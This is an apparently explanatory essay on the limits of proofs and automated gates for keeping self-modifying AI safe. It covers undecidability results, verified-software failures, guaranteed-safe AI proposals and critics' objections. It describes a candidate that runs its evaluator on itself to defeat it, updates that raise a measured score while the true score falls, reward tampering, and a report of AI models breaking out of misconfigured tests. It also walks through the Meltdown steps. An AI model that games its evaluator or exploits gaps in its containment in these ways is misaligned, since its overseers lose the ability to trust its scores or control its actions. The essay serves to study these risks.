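Some of these improvements may be useful. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. The test is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved. A gate that requires proof would block a system from replacing a slower, proven test with Miller's.

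### A candidate that defeats its evaluator

Most agents that edit themselves today rely on test scores, not proofs. Moser and colleagues ask what any automatic gate could guarantee if it always reached a verdict. Their gate compares an old program with a proposed replacement, then accepts or rejects the replacement. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. If the old program outputs 0 on that input, a replacement is an improvement exactly when it scores 1. Pérez-Acle's argument against checkers also applies to this gate. A replacement can be written to run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is.

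Moser and colleagues say that for a single gate their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that a gate can't do an easier job, in which it reads the code of the program that makes the proposals and only has to find one improvement if there is one. The proposing program can start its list with a candidate that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and fill the rest with copies of the old program. If the gate picks the first candidate, that candidate is bad, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

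Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to build, but one still exists. A system that sees enough of the gate's verdicts may also learn to predict them. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though people make mistakes too.

Like the theorem about testing programs for harm, these results don't rule out a gate that is sound but incomplete. Such a gate rejects any candidate it can't verify, so it may reject an improvement but never accepts a bad candidate.

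### Limits that restore the guarantee

Moser and colleagues' third theorem restores both guarantees by limiting the number of candidates, the steps for producing each one, and the steps for testing each one. The gate works within these limits and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the old program. With 100 candidates, and a million steps to produce each one and another million to test it, this takes about 201 million steps, including the test of the old program. The gate never accepts a candidate that fails to raise the score. If all the candidates are produced within their step limit and at least one raises the score, the gate finds one that does.

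The trick no longer works because the gate takes more steps to run than it allows any candidate. A candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time, so it scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it.

The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, which can rise while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates, each of which makes one task faster and sacrifices another. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

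| Update | Solved in time | Solved too late to count | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and by the end the system can solve only half of what it could at the start. No candidate tried to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing again with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. They don't know how fast the two scores could diverge if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

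The third theorem extends to agents that interact with an environment, but only if the gate can calculate the exact probability of everything the environment might do. This is possible for a simulated board game, but not for the customers who talk to a customer-service agent.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita asks about safety instead of improvement. He imagines a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version, and asks whether an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether the change leaves its status the same, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can do this if the rule meets three conditions:

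- What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed, however somebody wrote the code.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its status", which under these conditions some programs have and others don't.

Two of his conclusions do not follow. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is right about every program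 known to be safe. The undecidable part of his question is whether a program is safe now.

For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell which safe programs will stay safe. Suppose a program is safe if it gives some output on input 0, and the rule makes the new version do on input 0 whatever the old one did on input 1. Take a program that answers at once on input 0, but on input 1 first runs another program that may or may not halt. It is safe now, and it will be safe after the change exactly if the other program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a safe program stays safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

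The question is easy to answer for other rewriting rules. Suppose a program answers every question with an even number, and each rewrite adds 2 to all its answers. Every rewrite changes what the program computes, but it never gives an odd answer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but points out that the system then loses some of its capacity to improve.

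He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because examining everything the first AI might do would require a supervisor just as general, which would need its own supervisor, and so on. But a checker can be much simpler than whatever produced the proof, as in proof-carrying code, and it doesn't need to modify itself. The series of supervisors can therefore end with a small, fixed program that checks proofs.

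His warning about timing is more practical. If a system starts running its new version before the check is finished, it acts for a while without a certificate. Waiting for the check avoids this, but may cause substantial delays if checks are slow and changes are frequent.

### What has to stay fixed

Gumbau Mezquita is right that something must not change. If the definition of safety changed to suit whatever the system had become, every system would pass. In the counter's case, the evenness requirement and the guard must stay the same, but the chooser can keep changing everything else. If people want a better guard, they can check the new one themselves and install it. They may have to trust that *T* proves only true statements, but they don't have to prove this in *T* before they act.

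Under such a guard, a system forgoes every useful change for which nobody can find a proof. The counter forgoes nothing, because a guard can easily check whether a fixed number is even. A language model that improved itself by further training, which can change billions of parameters at once, would forgo much more. Nobody knows how to prove much about the parameters of even one version of such a model. A guard that required a proof after every round of training would reject almost every round, including those that made the model safer.

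## The assumptions a guarantee rests on

A guard that demands proofs can keep a counter even through any number of rewrites, but only if the computer adds and subtracts as the proofs assume. Every proof about a real system depends on assumptions like this. What a proof establishes is that

*M* ⊨ *S*

where *M* is a model of the system and its surroundings, and *S* is the specification. The formula means that every trace the model allows satisfies the specification. Mathematics can settle whether that is true, but not whether *M* fits the real system or *S* expresses what people want.

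If either is wrong, a system can fail even though its proof is correct. It can also fail because the proof checker accepted an invalid proof, or because the hardware doesn't behave as documented. Each of these problems has affected verified software.

### Specification, model, proof tools and hardware

In a *distributed system*, several computers hold copies of the same data and act as one, so that users don't notice when one of them crashes. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. By 2016 researchers had built three, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, with machine-checked proofs that they worked. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in them.

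IronFleet's specification didn't require its server to discard repeated requests, though many users would expect it to. Suppose a customer's computer sends the request "deposit £100", gets no reply and sends it again. The bank should make the deposit only once. IronFleet's server did discard repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved that, under the specification, a single request to a counter could leave it showing any value. The developers said they had known that the specification didn't cover repeated requests and didn't consider this a bug. They added a comment to the code to make the omission clear.

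Chapar relied on a wrong model of the network. It was meant to guarantee *causal consistency*, which implies that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. The proof assumed a reliable network, while the program sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. Fonseca and colleagues broke the guarantee like this:

1. Client A stores the text "NA" and then replaces it with "Request".
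2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in another place.
3. The network delivers A's first message again to the server that client C uses, and the server writes "NA" over "Request".
4. Client C finds "Reply", but where the request should be it finds "NA".

Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as modeled. They were right, but the network doesn't behave that way when Chapar runs over UDP.

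In IronFleet's case, the proof tools failed. A program called NuBuild ran a prover on each file and read only the first line of the resulting report. If the prover crashed, that line still listed no errors and the crash was mentioned only further down, so NuBuild passed the file even if the file contained a false statement. The prover did crash, because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, but the part of it that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

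The best-known hardware case is a pair of flaws called Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. Processors are supposed to stop a program from reading memory that belongs to the operating system, and proofs about operating systems usually take this for granted. On most Intel processors of the time, Meltdown let a program read that memory anyway:

1. The program asks for a forbidden byte, which is a number from 0 to 255.
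2. To save time, the processor starts on the next instructions before it has finished checking permission. These instructions use the byte to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory, and load whatever is there.
3. The permission check fails, and the processor cancels the results. According to its manual, nothing has happened. But the chosen place is still in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
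4. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

Spectre uses a similar trick against programs that check their own limits. Suppose a program reads memory cell *i* only if *i* is less than 100. It is easy to prove that the program never reads cell 100. But the processor may predict that the condition will hold and read cell 100 before the check is complete, and the cache can then reveal what was there. Google's researchers demonstrated this with small programs that Linux's eBPF verifier had approved. Linux developers later extended the verifier to account for such predictions, and seL4's developers added a defence against Meltdown to the verified kernel's Intel version. seL4's proofs were still correct, because they were about a processor without the flaw.

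### What testers found in verified software

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three systems:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement, are the hardest part to write correctly. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems for bugs, looking specifically for protocol mistakes among them, and found none in the protocols. They also read a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report bugs, but the result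 for the verified protocols is still impressive.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One version of Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another bug shows that it can be hard to say where the verified part ends. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server ran out of memory and crashed. A program had generated this function from verified code, but the proof assumed unlimited memory.

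Tests of compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, gave similar results. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported on Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the Utah researchers found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers this way, including 11 in CompCert, the only one with a proof.

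One CompCert bug affected a function that checks whether −1 is at most a number that is always 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program returned false. This bug and five like it were in the unverified part of CompCert that first processes the source code. Two others came from its model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. Another tool caught the invalid instructions before they could do any harm. In every other compiler they tested, the researchers found errors in the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's version of that stage, which has a correctness proof.

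CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the stage where the six bugs had been. The Utah team tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

In both studies, proof removed the kind of error it covered, and the remaining errors were mostly at the boundary of what had been proved. That boundary can be small, which helps testers. The code and specifications in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically came to a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 lines or more. A set of tests they built for these parts alone detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

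How much safer a proof makes the whole system depends on the share of failures it covers. Engineers formally verified part of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If proofs had prevented every software failure and nothing else, the failure rate would have been about 40 per cent instead of 50.

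Extending a proof to cover more of a system, as happened with CompCert, moves the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed. A compiler's proof can stop at the definition of the programming language, which experts have written down in detail. An AI that gives advice or designs drugs can harm people, so a proof that it is safe would also need to cover its effects on them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

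In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful computers should run only AI programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. They argue that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". In one of their examples, terrorists want to use AI to design and spread a virus. The design program would produce only molecules with a proof of safety, the machine that makes DNA would require another proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus wouldn't take off without a third.

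*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 others including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a more general scheme with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

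The world model can include two kinds of uncertainty, probabilities and ranges. In the water tank example from the discussion of shields, the valve might have at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking each time it is used. People might draw between 0 and 2 litres a minute, with no probability given for each amount. The proof then has to cover every pattern of use within that range. If only a stuck valve can cause a violation, the chance of a violation in 1,000 valve uses is at most 1 in 1,000, however much water people draw within the range.

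A guarantee in this scheme can therefore be a bound on probability instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong. Let *ε* be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows, and let *δ* be the probability that the world model is wrong. Then

P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δ*

The proof provides *ε*, but people have to estimate *δ* from evidence about the world. Suppose the proof gives an *ε* of one in a billion, and the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that their model omits something important. The total bound is then just over 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

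The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Under the plan, advanced AI would help experts write the world models and find the proofs. The resulting "gatekeeper" would let an AI control a specific process, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, only within proven limits. Many of the early grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists developing languages for the models.

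A narrower approach is to extract the useful part of a neural network and prove something about that part. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method worked out how the network did this and wrote it as an ordinary program. A verification tool then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones the network had never seen. The speaker calls this a toy example. The approach also leaves out anything that nobody can turn into a program. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognises her own mother.

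*Provably Safe AI* also proposes a law banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as existing law bans selling drugs without them. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't support requiring proofs. Regulators approve drugs based on clinical trials, which are statistical tests, and nobody has ever proved from a model of the human body that a drug is safe.

Song and colleagues judge that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems will behave, though they think further work may help. This view isn't limited to sceptics, since Tegmark was on the document's planning committee and helped coordinate the writing, and Dalrymple contributed to it. Song and colleagues add that guarantees can also apply to some parts of a system, which would leave people with less to control by other means.

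### Can anyone model harm?

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can build the world models it needs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a machine that makes DNA or RNA to order. For each sequence, a verifier would have to show that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. The critics argue that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate it inside a human body for years.

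Researchers are far from being able to do this. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated. A simulation also needs to know what state the body starts in. In 2024 scientists finished mapping one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proofs of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

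Harm that depends on what people believe may be even harder to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a politician's speech, and the developers can't know which. A genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context, so a specification would have to require more than truth. Physical harm also depends on the setting. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

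Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that one can prove things from these laws without simulating every detail. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, the spring has stiffness *k*, and *x* is the distance from the resting position, then

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*

Multiplying both sides by the speed, d*x*/d*t*, and integrating shows that the energy

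*E* = ½*m*(d*x*/d*t*)² + ½*kx*²

never changes. Since neither term can be negative, ½*kx*² is never more than *E*, and the weight never gets further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting position. With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, that is 20 cm, for as long as the spring obeys the equation.

This is an invariant like the counter's evenness, and it is a good answer to the claim that proofs require complete simulations. But the proof works because someone found a simple quantity that stays the same and limits what we care about. Energy is conserved in a human body too, if we count what flows in and out, but we can't use that to predict whether a virus will kill the person, and nobody knows of a simple quantity that we could use.

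Omohundro's better reply is to prove something about the machines that make DNA instead. At present, anyone can buy one with no controls on what it produces, and the DNA sequence of smallpox is public. He suggests that each machine should make only sequences digitally signed by a body responsible for safety, and should erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. Engineers could then try to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, which wouldn't require a model of any virus or human being.

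The guarantee would be useful, because a terrorist couldn't simply type in the smallpox genome. But it is much weaker than a proof that the machine never makes anything harmful. The experts who sign sequences might approve a dangerous one by mistake, and a terrorist might find an older machine that doesn't check signatures. Nobody can define the harm itself, so most of the realistic proposals in this debate similarly have a machine check for a specific action and leave people to judge which actions are harmful.

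Another reply is that guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide a known bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. The critics answer that for the worst dangers the bound would have to be very low, since a machine that makes a deadly virus once in 100 attempts is not safe. They also suspect that a loose bound would take nearly as much modelling as a tight one. That seems too pessimistic in general. Engineers often get a rough bound with little effort by assuming the worst about whatever they can't model. For example, they might assume that a car's brakes are weaker than they probably are. But assuming the worst about a new virus would mean banning it.

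Proponents also expect AI to do much of the work. Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI would soon become very good at proving theorems, and it has. But proving that a specification follows from a model doesn't establish that the model is true, which requires experiments as well as reasoning. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to be as capable as a human to turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

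*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this is not a substitute for other work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that if some developers built only verified tools, their competitors would still build general AI, which customers might prefer.

### Checking that the proof describes the machine

Even if a model is accurate, a buyer has to know that it describes the machine she has bought. Anyone can check the proof that the counter stays even. But a proof about a DNA machine describes a particular design, and the machine on the buyer's desk might have a faulty circuit or a secret way around the signature check. She would have to take it apart to be sure, and could damage it in the process. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it, so the company might send him a valid proof about one program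 and run another.

Proponents see this as a reason to build hardware that can prove what software it is running, with sensors that detect tampering. Such hardware would help, but somebody would still have to trust the factory that made it or inspect the factory's work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses hope that proofs will let companies and governments cooperate with little trust in each other. For physical systems, they would also need inspectors, as countries do under arms-control treaties.

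People also have to decide how much detail the model needs. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. A critic of Omohundro's proposals pointed out that it is trivial to prove from a circuit diagram that a ship never loses power, because the power supplies in circuit diagrams never fail. Modelling the ship atom by atom would include every fault, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Engineers have to choose a level of detail in between, and the proof doesn't show whether they have included enough.

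### When the system looks for gaps

Omohundro points out that civil engineers also rely on approximate models, and many of their bridges have stood for centuries. An AI that designed bridges could prove that each design follows the engineers' rules. But those rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stay up. An engineer who wanted it to fall down could probably find a design that followed every rule and still collapsed, because nobody wrote the rules to prevent sabotage.

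Once there is a gap in the model, the chooser's abilities and aims matter again. Suppose the counter runs on a faulty computer, and exactly one sequence of 40 moves makes it show 7. The evenness proof is then wrong about this computer. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 40 moves, so if the chooser tosses a coin at each step, the chance of a 7 is less than one in a trillion, and nobody is likely to notice the error. But a chooser that knows about the fault and wants a 7 will get one every time.

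This changes how much a doubtful model should worry us. Let *h* be the probability of harm if the model is wrong. The bound is then

P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *δh*

If the model of a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and *h* is 1 in 1,000, the second term is 1 in 100,000. For a bridge, *h* might be that low because most errors are small and engineers build in a margin. If a capable system is looking for the error and would use it to do harm, *h* could be close to 1. With the same 1 per cent chance of error, the term would then be about 1 in 100.

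Even a system that is neither hostile nor intelligent can find gaps in a model. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a simple evolutionary search to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The search kept whichever settings worked best on the real chip. Some components in the resulting circuit had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. A designer who modelled the chip as a set of on-off switches would have proved that those components made no difference.

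Attackers look for such gaps. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until electrical interference changes the data in neighboring rows. Ordinary programs hardly ever do this by accident, so a model in which reading memory never changes it is good enough for them, but not for programs written by an attacker.

Specifications have gaps too. Song and colleagues warn that a specification that works well in training and testing may reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances. They are especially concerned about *reward tampering*, in which an AI gets a better score by interfering with the process that evaluates it, and report that recent language models have shown early signs of it. They recommend that developers search for loopholes themselves, by hand or with automated tools. Greater capability can help an AI exploit loopholes, but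 it can also help developers find them. Developers still have to find every serious loophole, because a system could exploit any they miss.

Some gaps in a guarantee take no skill to find. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. A proof about isolation software can rule out this kind of accident only if it also covers how people configure the software.

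Designers can reduce the problem by giving the system fewer ways to affect anything. If it can make only 20 moves, each with two options, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and engineers can try them all on the actual computer. They would then find any fault that a particular sequence always triggers, even one they hadn't thought of. An agent that can write emails and run programs has too many possible actions to test them all, so its developers have to rely on their model for the rest.
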